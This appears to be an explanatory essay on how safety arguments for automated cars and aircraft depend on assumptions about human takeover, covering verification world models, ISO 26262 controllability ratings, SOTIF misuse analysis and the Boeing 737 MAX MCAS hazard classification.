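# Operator Behavioral Adaptation and Takeover Reliability in Safety Arguments for Automation

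## The human operator as an assumption in a safety argument

A safety argument is a structured case, with evidence and stated assumptions, that a system is acceptably safe in a given use. Manufacturers and operators write such arguments for cars, aircraft and chemical plants. For automated systems, the argument often includes the premise that when the automation meets something it cannot handle, a driver, pilot or control room operator will notice the problem or respond to a request, and regain control in time. This premise, the fallback assumption, is an empirical claim about people, who may behave differently after months of working with automation than they did when tested.

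### What verification proves

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a system has a stated property. The proof applies to a model of the system and relies on assumptions about everything outside the verified component.

Suppose engineers want to prove that a car with a lane-keeping controller never crosses the edge of its lane. They model the camera, the steering motor and the tires, including the case where the lane markings vanish and the controller can no longer steer. In that case, the modeled car starts 0.9 meters from the edge and drifts toward it at 0.3 meters per second. The time budget, meaning the time between the critical event and the point at which the car crosses the edge, is 3 seconds. To finish the proof, the engineers need an assumption about how quickly the driver responds. If they assume that the driver steers within 2 seconds, the car drifts at most 0.6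 meters and the theorem holds. If they assume 4 seconds, the car can drift 1.2 meters and the theorem is false. They cannot derive the driver's response time from the mathematics. A real driver who needs 4 seconds does not refute the 2-second theorem, which remains true of the model but does not apply to that car.

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) name the parts of such a proof in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. They wrote about advanced AI systems, but their terms apply equally well to a lane-keeping car. The world model is a mathematical description of how the system affects the world. The safety specification states which effects are acceptable. The verifier produces a proof that the system satisfies the specification relative to the world model, or a bound on the probability that it does. In the lane-keeping example, the specification is "never cross the edge", and the world model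 includes the driver, the road surface and the paint.

Drivers are much harder to model than lane paint. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone can build a model of human behavior that is both interpretable and highly accurate, so they propose using nondeterminism. The world model specifies a set of behaviors that the person might show, without assigning probabilities to them, and the verifier must prove that the specification holds for every behavior in the set. For the lane-keeping car, the dispute is then about which behaviors to include. Including "does nothing" accounts for sleeping drivers, but it makes the theorem false unless the car can bring itself to safety. The theorem is provable if the set omits "does nothing", but this omission is the fallback assumption that the driver will act.

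The same paper gives a simple rule for including uncertainty about the world model in the result. If a proof covers *n* steps and the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, the real system meets the specification with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. Suppose each takeover by the driver counts as one step, and drivers depart from the modeled behavior once in 1,000 takeovers. Even if the proof contains no mistake, the guaranteed probability over 1,000 takeovers falls to 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37 percent.

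Dalrymple and colleagues answer the objection that the world is too complicated to model by arguing that every safety strategy rests on beliefs about the world that could be wrong, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. That seems right, and it helps with the fallback assumption, because a critic can find the line about the driver and ask where it came from. Even if that line predicts well on average, that would not be enough. *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026), a survey of the predictive models that AI systems use for planning, concludes that predictive accuracy alone does not establish safety, since errors anywhere from observation to feedback can lead to unsafe decisions.

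Road testing has the same problem. If an autonomous vehicle drives a million miles without its test driver intervening, Dalrymple and colleagues write, its failure rate is probably below one per million miles in the same conditions. (The "probably" is weak, because a vehicle that averages one failure per million miles would pass such a test 37 percent of the time.) They add that the estimate might stop holding for the same vehicle if other drivers grow used to autonomous vehicles and start driving more aggressively around them.

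### The harm rate

A short formula shows how much work the fallback assumption does:

harm rate = rate of demands on the human × probability that the human fails a demand

or *h* = *d* × *p*. A demand is an occasion on which harm follows unless the person acts.

For *d*, suppose a commuter's lane-keeping car loses the lane on one stretch of worn markings. She drives that stretch twice each working day, so she faces ten demands a week. If the road authority repaints the markings, *d* drops to almost nothing, though neither the car nor the driver has changed.

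The same commuter can illustrate *p*. She has a child in the back seat and occasionally turns round just as the car reaches the worn stretch. If she corrects the steering too late on one pass in 10,000, then *p* is 0.0001 and *h* is 0.001 per week, or one lane departure in about 19 years. The system will seem perfectly safe to her, but 100,000 such commuters will have a hundred lane departures every week.

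The probability *p* is conditional on a demand, so it is easy to estimate wrongly. A driver who watches the road 99 percent of the time does not necessarily fail on 1 percent of demands, because demands do not arrive at random moments. For example, low sun can blind the camera and dazzle the driver at the same time. Dalrymple and colleagues state the general condition for redundant components: if each of two components has a failure rate of at most 1/*n*, the combined rate is at most 1/*n*², provided that the failures are independent. With *n* = 1,000, the combined rate is at most one in a million. A safety argument that treats the human as the backup component relies on the same calculation, so it also needs proof that the human's failures are independent of the automation's.

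Engineers can lower *d* by improving the machine, but their value for *p* rests mostly on a judgment about people, such as the controllability rating that the automotive standard ISO 26262 requires. If they cut *d* tenfold and claim a tenfold cut in harm, they are assuming that *p* stays the same, although the operator's behavior may depend on the system.

### Supervisors and fallback-ready users

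How an operator meets a demand depends on the role the designers have assigned. A supervisor must watch the automation continuously and intervene unprompted. The hard case for a supervisor is a silent failure, which the automation neither detects nor announces. The supervisor's chance of success is the probability of noticing in time multiplied by the probability of then acting correctly in time. A fallback-ready user may stop watching but must take over when the automation issues a takeover request. This role relies on the automation to detect the problem. If it misses its own failure, it sends no request, and the user may be reading, as the manufacturer allows.

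In road vehicles the boundary between the two jobs runs between Level 2 and Level 3 of a scale that SAE International, an engineering standards body, publishes as J3016. The scale has six levels, from 0 (no automation) to 5 (full automation). ISO and SAE International (2021), in *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems*, give the technically equivalent text. Three of the levels matter most for the fallback assumption:

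| Level | Who steers and controls speed | Who monitors the road | Who provides fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, partial automation | System | Driver, as supervisor | Driver, unprompted if necessary |
| 3, conditional automation | System | System | Fallback-ready user |
| 4, high automation | System | System | System |

At Level 2 the system may respond to some objects on the road, but the driver has to supervise it and do the rest of the driving. The taxonomy does not count a brief lapse as a system failure if it comes from an inherent limit of the Level 2 design. A car that misreads worn lane markings may therefore be working as designed, so the driver cannot count on a warning light.

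At Level 3, the system does all the driving within its operational design domain, the conditions it was designed for. If a traffic-jam feature on a freeway reaches a crash scene it cannot negotiate, it requests a takeover and keeps driving for at least several seconds while the user resumes control. Some Level 3 cars can also stop by themselves in favorable circumstances, such as beside a clear shoulder. Unlike Level 4, however, Level 3 does not guarantee this everywhere. If a Level 4 taxi develops a fault in a city center, it performs a minimal risk maneuver, which brings it to a stable, lower-risk state without any action by the passengers.

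FAME's *DDT fallback-ready user* (2025), an entry in an EU-funded glossary that follows J3016, describes the Level 3 user as someone qualified and able to drive who is receptive to requests and to evident vehicle failures. A burst tire is one such failure, because the user can feel it without a request. The entry states that Level 3 driving "assumes that a fallback-ready user is available", and that Levels 4 and 5 make no such assumption.

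The levels assign roles, and the ISO and SAE taxonomy states that a role is an expectation that follows from the design. It gives the example of a driver using adaptive cruise control who fails to monitor the road but "still has the role of driver". A system's level is therefore not evidence of what people do, and a safety argument cannot cite Level 2 to show that somebody is watching.

The supervisor's role is spreading as carmakers sell hands-free "Level 2+" systems, which leave responsibility with the driver, instead of Level 3 systems. S&P Global's *Why level 2+ is outpacing level 3 autonomous driving* (2026) reported in April that BMW was discontinuing its Level 3 system in that year's 7 Series facelift and that Mercedes-Benz would probably drop its own from two models. The analysts blame high cost, weak demand, narrow operating conditions, slow regulation and the manufacturer's liability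 while Level 3 is active. J3016 has no Level 2+ category, and one of its drafters told SAE's magazine, Autonomous Vehicle Engineering (2021), that there are no in-between levels. However capable a Level 2+ system is, its driver is still a supervisor, and the safety argument depends on that driver catching silent failures.

### Bainbridge's "Ironies of Automation"

The classic case against taking this for granted predates all such cars. In *Ironies of Automation*, a short paper on process plants with examples from flight decks, Bainbridge (1983) argues that automation can expand the problems with the human operator that it was supposed to remove.

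Her argument begins with designers who regard the operator as unreliable and inefficient and therefore automate whatever they can. They leave the operator with the tasks they cannot think how to automate. These tasks are an arbitrary collection, and the designers may have given the operator little support for them. They amount to monitoring the automation and, when something goes wrong, taking over or calling somebody who can.

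Taking over from automation requires manual skill. An experienced operator brings a plant to a new setting smoothly and with few actions, while a beginner makes the output swing around the target. Physical skills deteriorate without use, so an expert who has spent a long time monitoring may be a beginner again. Operators also need knowledge of the process, which people retrieve well only if they use it often. Finally, they need a picture of what the plant is doing at that moment. Operators of manual plants would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to build that picture. Someone who must take over quickly doesn't have that time and must decide with minimal information.

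Operators usually take over because something is wrong with the process, so they need to take unusual actions. They should then be more skilled than average and less heavily loaded. But automation has deprived them of practice, and the effort of correcting their own clumsy control adds to the load.

Bainbridge also doubts that operators can monitor automation reliably. Citing laboratory studies of vigilance, she holds that even a highly motivated person can keep effective visual attention for only about half an hour on a source where very little happens. An automatic alarm must therefore detect rare faults, and somebody then has to notice when the alarm is broken. Making the operator keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. The operator also cannot check the computer's decisions in real time, because the plant's owners installed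 it to decide faster than a person and take more into account. The operator can only judge whether the decisions look acceptable.

Bainbridge argues that automation paradoxically gives the operator a task that only someone in continuous control can do. She adds that the most successful systems, which rarely need intervention, may need the greatest investment in training. Each demand in the formula also gives the operator practice, so a very low *d* leaves the operator with hardly any. This effect may have been hard to see in 1983 because many of the people monitoring plants were former manual operators, who still used skills that their successors would never acquire.

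The paper argues from known psychology and reports no takeover experiment. It is unclear how far the half-hour limit from vigilance studies carries over to a busy road, where there is plenty to look at. Bainbridge thinks human fallback can work in some cases, depending on how much time the operator has. If the process can run on for several minutes while the operator works out what is happening, a manual shutdown is usable. Somewhat faster failures call for responses that the operator has overlearned through frequent practice on a realistic simulator. Failures that develop within a few seconds and without warning need a reliable automatic response. If no such response is possible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she recommends not building the process. A car that drifts out of its lane in 3 seconds falls in this last range, where she would not rely on a person. She also wants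 automatic systems to fail obviously rather than silently.

Training and better design do not automatically solve the problem. In *The ironies of 'human factors'*, Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) argue that human factors engineering, which relies on training, procedures, design and more automation, is also a solution that enlarges its own problem.

Later research has identified more things that can go wrong. *Shared control versus traded control in driving* (de Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink, 2022) lists six pitfalls of automation, including deskilling and behavioral adaptation, which is a change in user behavior that the designers did not intend. Three changes affect the fallback assumption most directly. First, people may take more risk because they feel better protected, which is called risk compensation. For example, a driver who follows the car ahead more closely leaves less time for any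 takeover and may raise *d* as well as *p*. Second, people may check reliable automation less often than a stated standard requires, and so miss failures or notice them late. Researchers call this complacency, and it is most serious for a supervisor, because only checking will reveal a silent failure. Third, people may lose the skill to control the system by hand, so even an operator who notices the problem at once can handle it badly.

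## Driver controllability ratings in automotive safety standards

Carmakers account for the driver in a safety argument mainly through ISO 26262, the industry's standard for failures of electrical and electronic systems. Under this standard, engineers rate how well people could cope with each failure. The rating helps determine how much work must go into preventing the failure, with less required when engineers expect drivers to cope well.

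The current edition of ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), which ISO lists as due for revision, covers hazards from malfunctioning electronics. It excludes nominal performance, meaning how well the electronics work when nothing has broken. The standard therefore applies to a steering motor that turns by itself, but not to a lane-keeping camera that misreads worn paint because of a known design limit. A second standard, ISO 21448, covers the camera.

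### From a hazard to an integrity level

The analysis takes place in the concept phase, before engineers settle the detailed design. They list the ways a function could go wrong, combine each with the situations the car might be in, and give each combination three ratings.

Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening injuries with uncertain survival, or fatal ones). Exposure runs from E0 (incredible) to E4 (high probability) and rates how likely the car is to be in the situation, such as driving on a highway, not how often the part fails. Controllability is the ability of the people involved, usually drivers, to avoid the harm by reacting in time. A pedestrian who can jump aside also counts.

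An annex to the standard gives guidance on the controllability classes as percentages of drivers or other road users:

| Class | Name | Share who can usually avoid the harm |
|---|---|---|
| C0 | Controllable in general | Practically everyone |
| C1 | Simply controllable | 99 percent or more |
| C2 | Normally controllable | 90 to 99 percent |
| C3 | Difficult to control or uncontrollable | Less than 90 percent |

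A lookup table turns the three ratings into either an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), from A, the least demanding, to D, or QM, which means that ordinary quality management is enough. The table is equivalent to adding the three digits. A total of 10 gives ASIL D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B, 7 gives A, and anything lower gives QM. A hazard rated C0 needs no ASIL. Engineers repeat this for every situation and assign the hazard the most demanding result.

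Suppose a fault makes the power-steering motor turn the wheels while the car is on a highway. A resulting crash could be fatal (S3), and people often drive on highways (E4). If engineers judge that fewer than 90 percent of drivers could keep the car in its lane, the rating is C3 and the hazard is ASIL D. For the same fault, road and possible injuries, a C2 rating would lower the hazard to ASIL C, and a C1 rating would lower it to ASIL B.

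A hazard's rating can depend heavily on which controls the driver is assumed to have. In *Functional Safety Assessment Of a Generic Automated Lane Centering System*, a study for the US road safety agency NHTSA, Brewer, Becker and colleagues (2018) gave ASIL D to unintended sideways motion caused by the steering system. They gave the same motion only ASIL B when a brake fault caused it, because they assumed that the driver could still steer.

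The level determines how rigorously engineers must design, analyze and test the system, and it sets a target for random hardware failures. The target is fewer than one dangerous failure in 100 million operating hours for ASIL D, and fewer than one in 10 million for ASIL C.

In the formula *h* = *d* × *p*, the looser target allows a larger *d* because it assumes a smaller *p*. If a million cars each run for 400 hours a year, hardware that just meets the ASIL D target produces 4 steering failures a year across the fleet, and hardware that just meets the ASIL C target produces 40. If one driver in ten fails to correct the steering, which is the worst that C2 allows, 4 of those 40 failures end in harm. ASIL D hardware would lead to the same number if no driver ever corrected the steering. But if half the drivers fail, the ASIL C fleet has 20 harmful events a year, and hardware tests would not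 reveal the difference.

### How engineers justify the rating

Most ratings rest on expert judgment, often by analogy with a situation that researchers have studied. Brewer and colleagues had to judge what a driver would do if the lane centering system failed. They agreed that a notification of the failure would resemble a lane departure warning, and cited a study in which disengaged drivers took about 0.7 seconds to steer after such a warning and their cars strayed up to about a meter out of the lane. The analogy is sensible but optimistic, because someone who gets a lane departure warning was already steering, while someone who has used lane centering for an hour may first have to realize that they need to steer again.

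Engineers can also test the rating on people. The usual reference is PReVENT's *Code of Practice for the Design and Evaluation* (2009), which experts in the European industry project RESPONSE 3 wrote for driver assistance systems. Under the code, engineers can decide what counts as coping with the failure, such as staying in the lane, and then expose 20 ordinary drivers to it without telling them it is coming. If all 20 cope, the test supports a C2 rating.

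To see how much this test proves, let *r* be the true share of drivers who would cope. If the engineers pick *n* drivers at random, the chance that all of them cope is *r*ⁿ. At 95 percent confidence, a perfect result rules out every value of *r* for which that chance is below 5 percent. The lowest value that it does not rule out satisfies

*r*ⁿ = 0.05, so *r* = 0.05^(1/*n*).

For 20 drivers this gives 0.861, which engineers usually round down to 85 percent.

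| Drivers tested, all of whom cope | Share of all drivers who can cope, at 95 percent confidence |
|---|---|
| 20 | At least 86.1 percent |
| 29 | At least 90.2 percent |
| 299 | At least 99.0 percent |

The 20-driver test is therefore too weak to establish the 90 percent threshold for C2. If only 89 percent of drivers can control a failure, the correct rating is C3, yet the failure has about a 10 percent chance of passing. The test can also reject good designs. A failure that 95 percent of drivers can control deserves C2, but there is a 64 percent chance that at least one of the 20 drivers will fail to control it. The sample of 20 is a compromise with the cost of running such trials. It is useful as a basic check, but it should not be the only evidence for a figure as precise as 90 percent.

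C1 is much harder to demonstrate. All 299 drivers in a test must control the failure, or 472 out of 473. Even if 99.9 percent of drivers can control the failure, a test of 299 will include at least one who can't about a quarter of the time. Few development projects can afford to test that many drivers, so C1 is the rating that engineers are most likely to support with judgment alone, although it saves more engineering work than any other rating except C0.

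Testing 20 people fifteen times each would not solve this problem. The formula assumes independent drivers, and people usually respond better after experiencing a failure, which is known as the first-failure effect.

### Drivers outside the test

The calculation also assumes that the volunteers resemble the drivers who will encounter the failure on the road, including in alertness. This assumption is a bigger problem than the sample size. Volunteers have just been briefed, are in an unfamiliar car and know that researchers are watching them. An owner who encounters the same failure may have driven home with the system every evening for a year. Testing 299 volunteers instead of 20 would make the estimate for volunteers more precise, but it would not show whether that estimate applies to owners.

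Brewer and colleagues questioned the assumption that drivers are attentive. They cited reports of drivers misusing Level 2 systems and simulator studies in which drivers braked 0.8 to 1.5 seconds later after less than an hour of automated driving. They concluded that a Level 2 driver may not always be able to resume control immediately, and they rated each hazard of Level 2 lane centering for two types of driver. The "not engaged" case represents foreseeable misuse.

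| Hazard | Level 2, driver engaged | Level 2, driver not engaged | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| System steers too little and the car leaves its lane | B | D | D |
| System stops working without warning | B | D | D |
| System and driver hand over control improperly | B | D | D |
| System steers too much and the car leaves its lane | D | D | D |

In three of the four rows, the ASIL rises by two levels when the driver stops paying attention. In the last row, the hazard is already at ASIL D with an attentive driver, because the analysts assumed no limit on how hard the system could turn the wheel and attention does not help enough. A designer who chose a weaker motor that the driver could easily overpower might argue for a lower rating. That argument would require the driver's hands to be on the wheel, and a hands-free system encourages drivers to take them off.

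It doesn't take a wholly inattentive population to produce a two-level jump. Suppose that 99 percent of drivers can handle a failure when they are watching the road, but only half can when they are looking at a phone. A test with attentive volunteers would support C1, given enough of them. If owners look at their phones 20 percent of the time and failures arrive at random moments, the share who fail is

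0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.108,

or 10.8 percent, which is C3. At severity S3 and exposure E4, the hazard moves from ASIL B to ASIL D. These figures are invented, but they show that the rating can depend far more on how often people look away than on how well they drive. Engineers choose the rating in the concept phase, when no owner has yet formed any habits with the system.

The industry has taken some of this into account. A later code of practice for automated driving from EUCAR (2022), the carmakers' research council, has separate chapters on controllability tests with customers, on driver monitoring, and on mode awareness, trust and misuse.

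### Foreseeable misuse under ISO 21448

ISO 21448 covers the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF). It applies when a system works as designed but still causes danger because its specification is incomplete or its sensors are inadequate for the conditions. The standard calls such a weakness a functional insufficiency and the circumstance that exposes it a triggering condition. Heavy fog, for example, is a triggering condition for a camera that cannot detect objects in low contrast.

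This analysis covers drivers mostly under misuse, meaning use that the manufacturer did not intend. Direct misuse can trigger dangerous behavior, as when a driver switches on a highway system in a town where it does not react to pedestrians. Indirect misuse does not trigger the behavior but makes the outcome worse. The standard example is driver inattention, which lowers controllability when the system goes wrong. Manufacturers must consider reasonably foreseeable misuse of either kind, so they cannot assume that every driver is watching.

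The standard excludes abuse, which includes driving by someone who is incapable of taking over, because nobody can produce reliable statistics on it. A drunk driver seems to be a clear case, but a sober driver who falls asleep because the car has left them with nothing to do is harder to classify. That driver is also incapable of taking over, but the design may have contributed, and a manufacturer could foresee it. Treating this as abuse would exclude one of the effects of automation that the analysis most needs to cover.

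In 2025 the Dutch research organization TNO tried applying SOTIF to the interface between car and driver, for a ministry that was considering adding human factors to vehicle approval. In *Application of SOTIF for the assessment of HMIs*, van der Ploeg, Subraveti and colleagues (2025) looked at mode confusion, in which a driver misunderstands what the automation is doing or can do. They diagrammed the driving modes of a BMW 740d, which has functions from Level 0 to Level 3, using the owner's manual and, where it was unclear, simple vehicle tests. They then diagrammed the messages that pass between car and driver during two mode changes, from hands-on to hands-free assistance and from Level 3 back to manual driving, and considered whether each message might not be sent, noticed or understood. Finally, they drove the car on highways near Düsseldorf to test the weak points.

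The most instructive event lasted a few seconds and involved the Level 3 system, which drives in traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. A test driver had just switched it on when the queue ahead began to speed up. This took the car outside the system's permitted conditions, and the system issued a takeover request. The driver saw the gap opening and pressed the accelerator to the floor while only lightly touching the steering wheel. The car ignored the accelerator until he gripped the wheel firmly.

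van der Ploeg and colleagues identified two insufficiencies here. The driver misread the request, since he thought that controlling the speed was the way to take over, and the car did not tell him why his input had no effect. The car was following the rules, because the UN regulation for such systems lets the accelerator switch them off only if the driver is also holding the wheel. Other drivers managed the handover in situations where they had no urgent reason to accelerate. A controllability test with steady traffic could therefore have recorded a perfect score and missed the problem.

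In another run, as the car approached roadworks, it displayed a message that the system would end soon but gave no countdown. The takeover request then came suddenly. The driver happened to be watching the road and responded promptly, but the researchers thought a distracted driver could easily have missed the message or expected more time.

The trial shows that a SOTIF analysis can find specific, fixable faults in a handover, including one that an alert driver could not avoid. It does not give a failure probability or estimate how often mode confusion would lead to harm. The researchers acknowledged that their test matrix probably missed some triggering conditions. They also assumed that the user had read the manual and relied on it alone, but noted that experience with other cars might change what people expect. To estimate *p*, a manufacturer would still need data on many drivers over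 a long period. Such data could exist only after release, when ISO 21448 provides for monitoring.

### Shared control and the C3 option

Some safety engineers think the problem is the concept of controllability itself, which assumes that the driver is part of the control loop and so always knows the situation. Monkhouse (2022), in *Conceptualising automated driving shared control hazard causes*, argues that automation challenges human control as the main basis for dealing with hazards, and that engineers need to re-examine controllability for cars that share the driving with a person. In the BMW handover, for example, no component broke and the driver reacted quickly, but the driver's understanding of taking over differed from the one built into the car. A rating of how well drivers respond to a broken part does not describe that hazard well.

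Monkhouse's alternative starts by listing the abilities that driving requires and who is responsible for each. Engineers then look for ways this division of responsibility could go wrong, and build a safety argument from the results. She applied the method herself to driver assistance and to partial and conditional automation, and worked through a highly automated vehicle with engineers from Oxbotica. She calls the method a proof of concept that needs further evaluation before practitioners can rely on it. It should help engineers find hazards that the controllability rating hides, but they would still need evidence about how often drivers fail.

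Defenders of ISO 26262 reply that assessors who do not trust the driver can assign C3. Brewer and colleagues did this for Levels 4 and 5, where the standard gave them no clear guidance and some vehicles might have no steering wheel or pedals. Shastry (2018), in *Functional Safety Assessment in Autonomous Vehicles*, prefers to modify the integrity levels, arguing that controllability no longer applies to such vehicles. For a car without pedals, the two approaches have much the same effect, because if controllability is always rated C3, only severity and exposure determine the ASIL.

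For Levels 2 and 3, the reply is correct that the standard does not force anyone to assume an attentive driver, but C3 is expensive. A system that is allowed to shut off after a fault can use two controllers that compare their results and shut down if they disagree. A system that must keep steering after a fault may need three controllers that vote, along with backup sensors and power supplies. The steering and brakes have to meet the same requirement, because a redundant lane centering computer cannot steer the car if the steering motor has failed. A carmaker that can plausibly describe its driver as engaged avoids much of this cost, so it has a reason to prefer that description.

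C3 also covers everything from a failure that 89 percent of drivers can handle to one that nobody can. Within that range, a better warning that raises the share from 20 to 80 percent leaves the ASIL unchanged, though it would prevent most of the remaining harm. A high ASIL addresses only malfunctions, so building the camera to ASIL D does not stop it from misreading worn paint when it is working as designed.

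A safety argument can also depend on the driver even when the controllability rating assumes that the driver may be unable to respond. ISO 26262 requires a safe state for each hazard, meaning a mode of operation without unreasonable risk, and for many driver assistance systems that state is "off". For example, engineers might rate the loss of lane centering C3 because the driver may be looking at a phone. They then build the system to ASIL D, so that it detects almost every fault and switches itself off. If it switches off on a bend, the driver has to steer, although the rating assumed that the driver may be looking at a phone. To be consistent, the engineers would have to choose a safe state that works without the driver, such as a minimal risk maneuver.

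## Pilot response assumptions in aircraft certification

Aircraft certification also gives credit for a person's response, but less visibly than the controllability rating in cars. Carmakers rate severity and controllability separately, while aircraft manufacturers rate only the severity of a failure's effects. When manufacturers judge those effects, they may assume that the pilots deal with the failure. If pilots can easily correct a fault that would otherwise destroy the airplane, the fault may get a fairly mild rating.

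The rating comes from a functional hazard assessment, in which engineers list what each function could do wrong and assign each failure to a class. The class determines how rare the failure must be:

| Class | Typical effect | Highest allowed probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | No numerical proof required |
| Major | Less control or redundancy, or noticeably more work | 1 in 100,000 |
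| Hazardous | Large loss of safety margin, possible serious injuries | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Loss of the airplane, many deaths | 1 in 1 billion |

A failure's severity class also determines how closely engineers must examine the design. For hazardous and catastrophic failures, they trace the effects of each component failure and work out which combinations could cause the hazard. They can skip both analyses for a major failure. A fault that pushes an airplane's nose down is major if the engineers expect the crew to correct it with some extra effort, but catastrophic if they expect the crew to lose control. The system must be 10,000 times more reliable if the fault is catastrophic.

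### How Boeing classified MCAS

The Boeing 737 MAX has larger engines than the previous 737, and they tended to push the nose up when the airplane flew at a high angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. To counter this, Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that moved the horizontal stabilizer on the tail to push the nose down. MCAS worked only in manual flight with the flaps retracted, and it relied on one angle-of-attack sensor at a time. Pilots could stop or reverse it with the electric trim switches on the control wheel, but if the sensor still showed a high angle, MCAS started again five seconds later.

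After two 737 MAX airplanes crashed, the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) examined how Boeing had assessed the safety of the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). According to the NTSB's September 2019 report, *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process*, Boeing had classified unwanted MCAS activation in normal flight as a "major" hazard. Boeing assumed that pilots would readily recognize the problem from the moving trim wheel, the changing flight path or the heavier control column. It also assumed that they would hold the nose up with the column and immediately trim away the force. If the stabilizer kept moving, Boeing expected them to recognize a "runaway stabilizer" and follow a memorized procedure that includes using two cutout switches to turn off the electric trim. Boeing used these assumptions for all its models, and they were consistent with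 US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) rules and guidance.

The assumptions also included a time limit. The FAA had asked a panel from its own staff, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities to review the certification. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) traces the limit to FAA guidance for flight tests. The guidance often allows 1 second for recognition, meaning the time until the pilot realizes that something is wrong, and 3 seconds for reaction, meaning the time from then until the pilot starts to correct it. MCAS moved the stabilizer at 0.27 degrees per second, so in 4 seconds it would move

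0.27 × 4 = 1.08 degrees,

which Boeing expected a pilot to overcome easily.

The guidance was meant for test pilots, who know which failure is coming and have to wait before responding so that the test is not too easy. Manufacturers seem to have used this deliberate delay to predict how quickly airline pilots would respond on routine flights. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no studies to support the figures. The 3-second figure dates back at least to guidance from 1968, when crews watched their autopilots constantly. A manufacturer had to justify its recognition time only if it assumed less than 1 second, so it could apply the standard figure to a confusing failure without evidence.

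Boeing tested pilots' responses to unwanted MCAS activation in an engineering simulator. It moved the simulated stabilizer as MCAS would, so the pilots saw the trim wheel turn, felt the column grow heavier and noticed the nose dropping. Boeing told the NTSB that it wanted to evaluate the response regardless of what caused the activation, so it did not simulate a faulty angle-of-attack sensor. On a real flight, that fault would also disturb the airspeed and altitude displays, trigger warnings that the captain's and first officer's readings disagreed, and set off the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall. The pilots in the simulator had a single problem, and all three cues were caused by it.

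The original MCAS design could move the stabilizer by at most 0.6 degrees per activation, but in 2016 Boeing extended the function to lower speeds, where it needed up to 2.5 degrees. Pilots reassessed the hazard in a simulator and Boeing kept its classification as major, but the tests never moved the stabilizer by the full 2.5 degrees. Two uncorrected activations of that size were enough to move the stabilizer to its nose-down limit. Boeing's engineers and test pilots had considered repeated activations and judged them no worse than a single one, because they assumed that the crew would restore the trim after each one.

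MCAS was allowed to rely on one sensor because its failure was rated major. By the time of the first crash, the MAX fleet had flown roughly 500,000 hours with two sensors per airplane, and one sensor had sent MCAS badly wrong data. That suggests a rate of about one failure per million sensor hours, though an estimate from one event is very rough. At that rate, a single sensor comfortably meets the limit for a major failure but misses the limit for a hazardous one by a factor of ten.

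Boeing did class the failure as hazardous in a less common part of the flight envelope (the range of speeds and maneuvers the airplane can fly). It met the limit of 1 in 10 million flight hours partly by factoring in a 1 in 1,000 chance that the airplane would be in that part, so the system itself could fail as often as once in 10,000 hours. The Joint Authorities Technical Review noted that this was not a standard way to show compliance.

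### What the crews faced

The first crew known to have encountered the failure survived. On October 28, 2018, a Lion Air MAX left Denpasar for Jakarta with a newly installed left sensor that read about 20 degrees too high. The stick shaker started at takeoff and continued for the rest of the flight. When MCAS activated, the captain pulled the column back within 2 to 3 seconds. The crew took 3 minutes and 40 seconds, and 12 activations, to decide to use the cutout switches. They then flew on to Jakarta, trimming by hand. Before departure, an engineer had briefed the captain on the airplane's recent faults, which may have helped.

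The next morning a different crew took off in the same airplane. The captain pulled back less than 2 seconds after the first activation, but he used the electric trim only after MCAS had been moving the stabilizer for 10 seconds the first time and 8 seconds the second. MCAS went on to activate more than 20 times in about six minutes. The captain countered it while the first officer searched for the checklist for unreliable airspeed and air traffic control gave them one heading after another. They never identified the runaway stabilizer. The captain then handed over control without explaining how much trim he had been using. The first officer used too little, and the force on the column reached 103 pounds, above the regulatory limit of 75 pounds for short-term use. The airplane crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

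Both Lion Air captains would have passed a test that timed only the first movement of the column. They quickly noticed the nose dropping and responded, but they took minutes to identify the cause or never did. The 4-second assumption allows no separate time for working out which of several procedures applies.

MCAS also behaved differently from the runaway stabilizer that pilots had trained for. A typical runaway is continuous, while MCAS stopped and then started again after a pause. On the MAX, pulling back on the column normally interrupted nose-down electric trim, but not while MCAS was operating. The stick shaker may have drowned out the sound of the trim wheel. The pilots' manual did not explain MCAS. Boeing had proposed leaving it out, and the FAA had agreed, on the grounds that the system worked in the background and required no new procedure.

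On March 10, 2019, just after an Ethiopian Airlines flight took off from Addis Ababa, the reading from its left angle-of-attack sensor jumped to 59 degrees above the right one. According to the NTSB, the captain partly countered the first MCAS input and fully countered the second, but the airplane remained trimmed nose-down. The pilots then discussed the cutout switches, and the flight data suggest that they used them, as Boeing expected. However, the switches also turned off the electric trim, so the pilots could correct the remaining error only with the manual trim wheel, which becomes harder to turn as speed and the trim error increase. About 32 seconds before impact, the data show two brief electric trim inputs, which suggest that the crew had turned the electric trim back on. MCAS activated again five seconds later, and the airplane dived. All 157 people on board died.

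This crew recognized the failure but could not complete the correction. Pilots needed to restore the trim electrically before using the cutout switches, and the Joint Authorities Technical Review recommended that the procedure emphasize this order more. It also found that Boeing's engineering simulator did not reproduce the forces on the hand-turned trim wheel, so a test there could not have shown how hard the last step, turning the wheel, was.

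### Experiments with expected and unexpected failures

The panel cited several FAA studies of private and other general aviation pilots, who sometimes took many seconds, or even many minutes, to recognize and respond to malfunctions. These pilots may have much less training than airline crews. The panel's evidence on airline pilots came from NASA research by Casner, Geven and Williams (2013), *The Effectiveness of Airline Pilot Training for Abnormal Events*. According to the Joint Authorities Technical Review, that research found substantially longer recognition and reaction times than the FAA guidance assumes, even for events the pilots expected.

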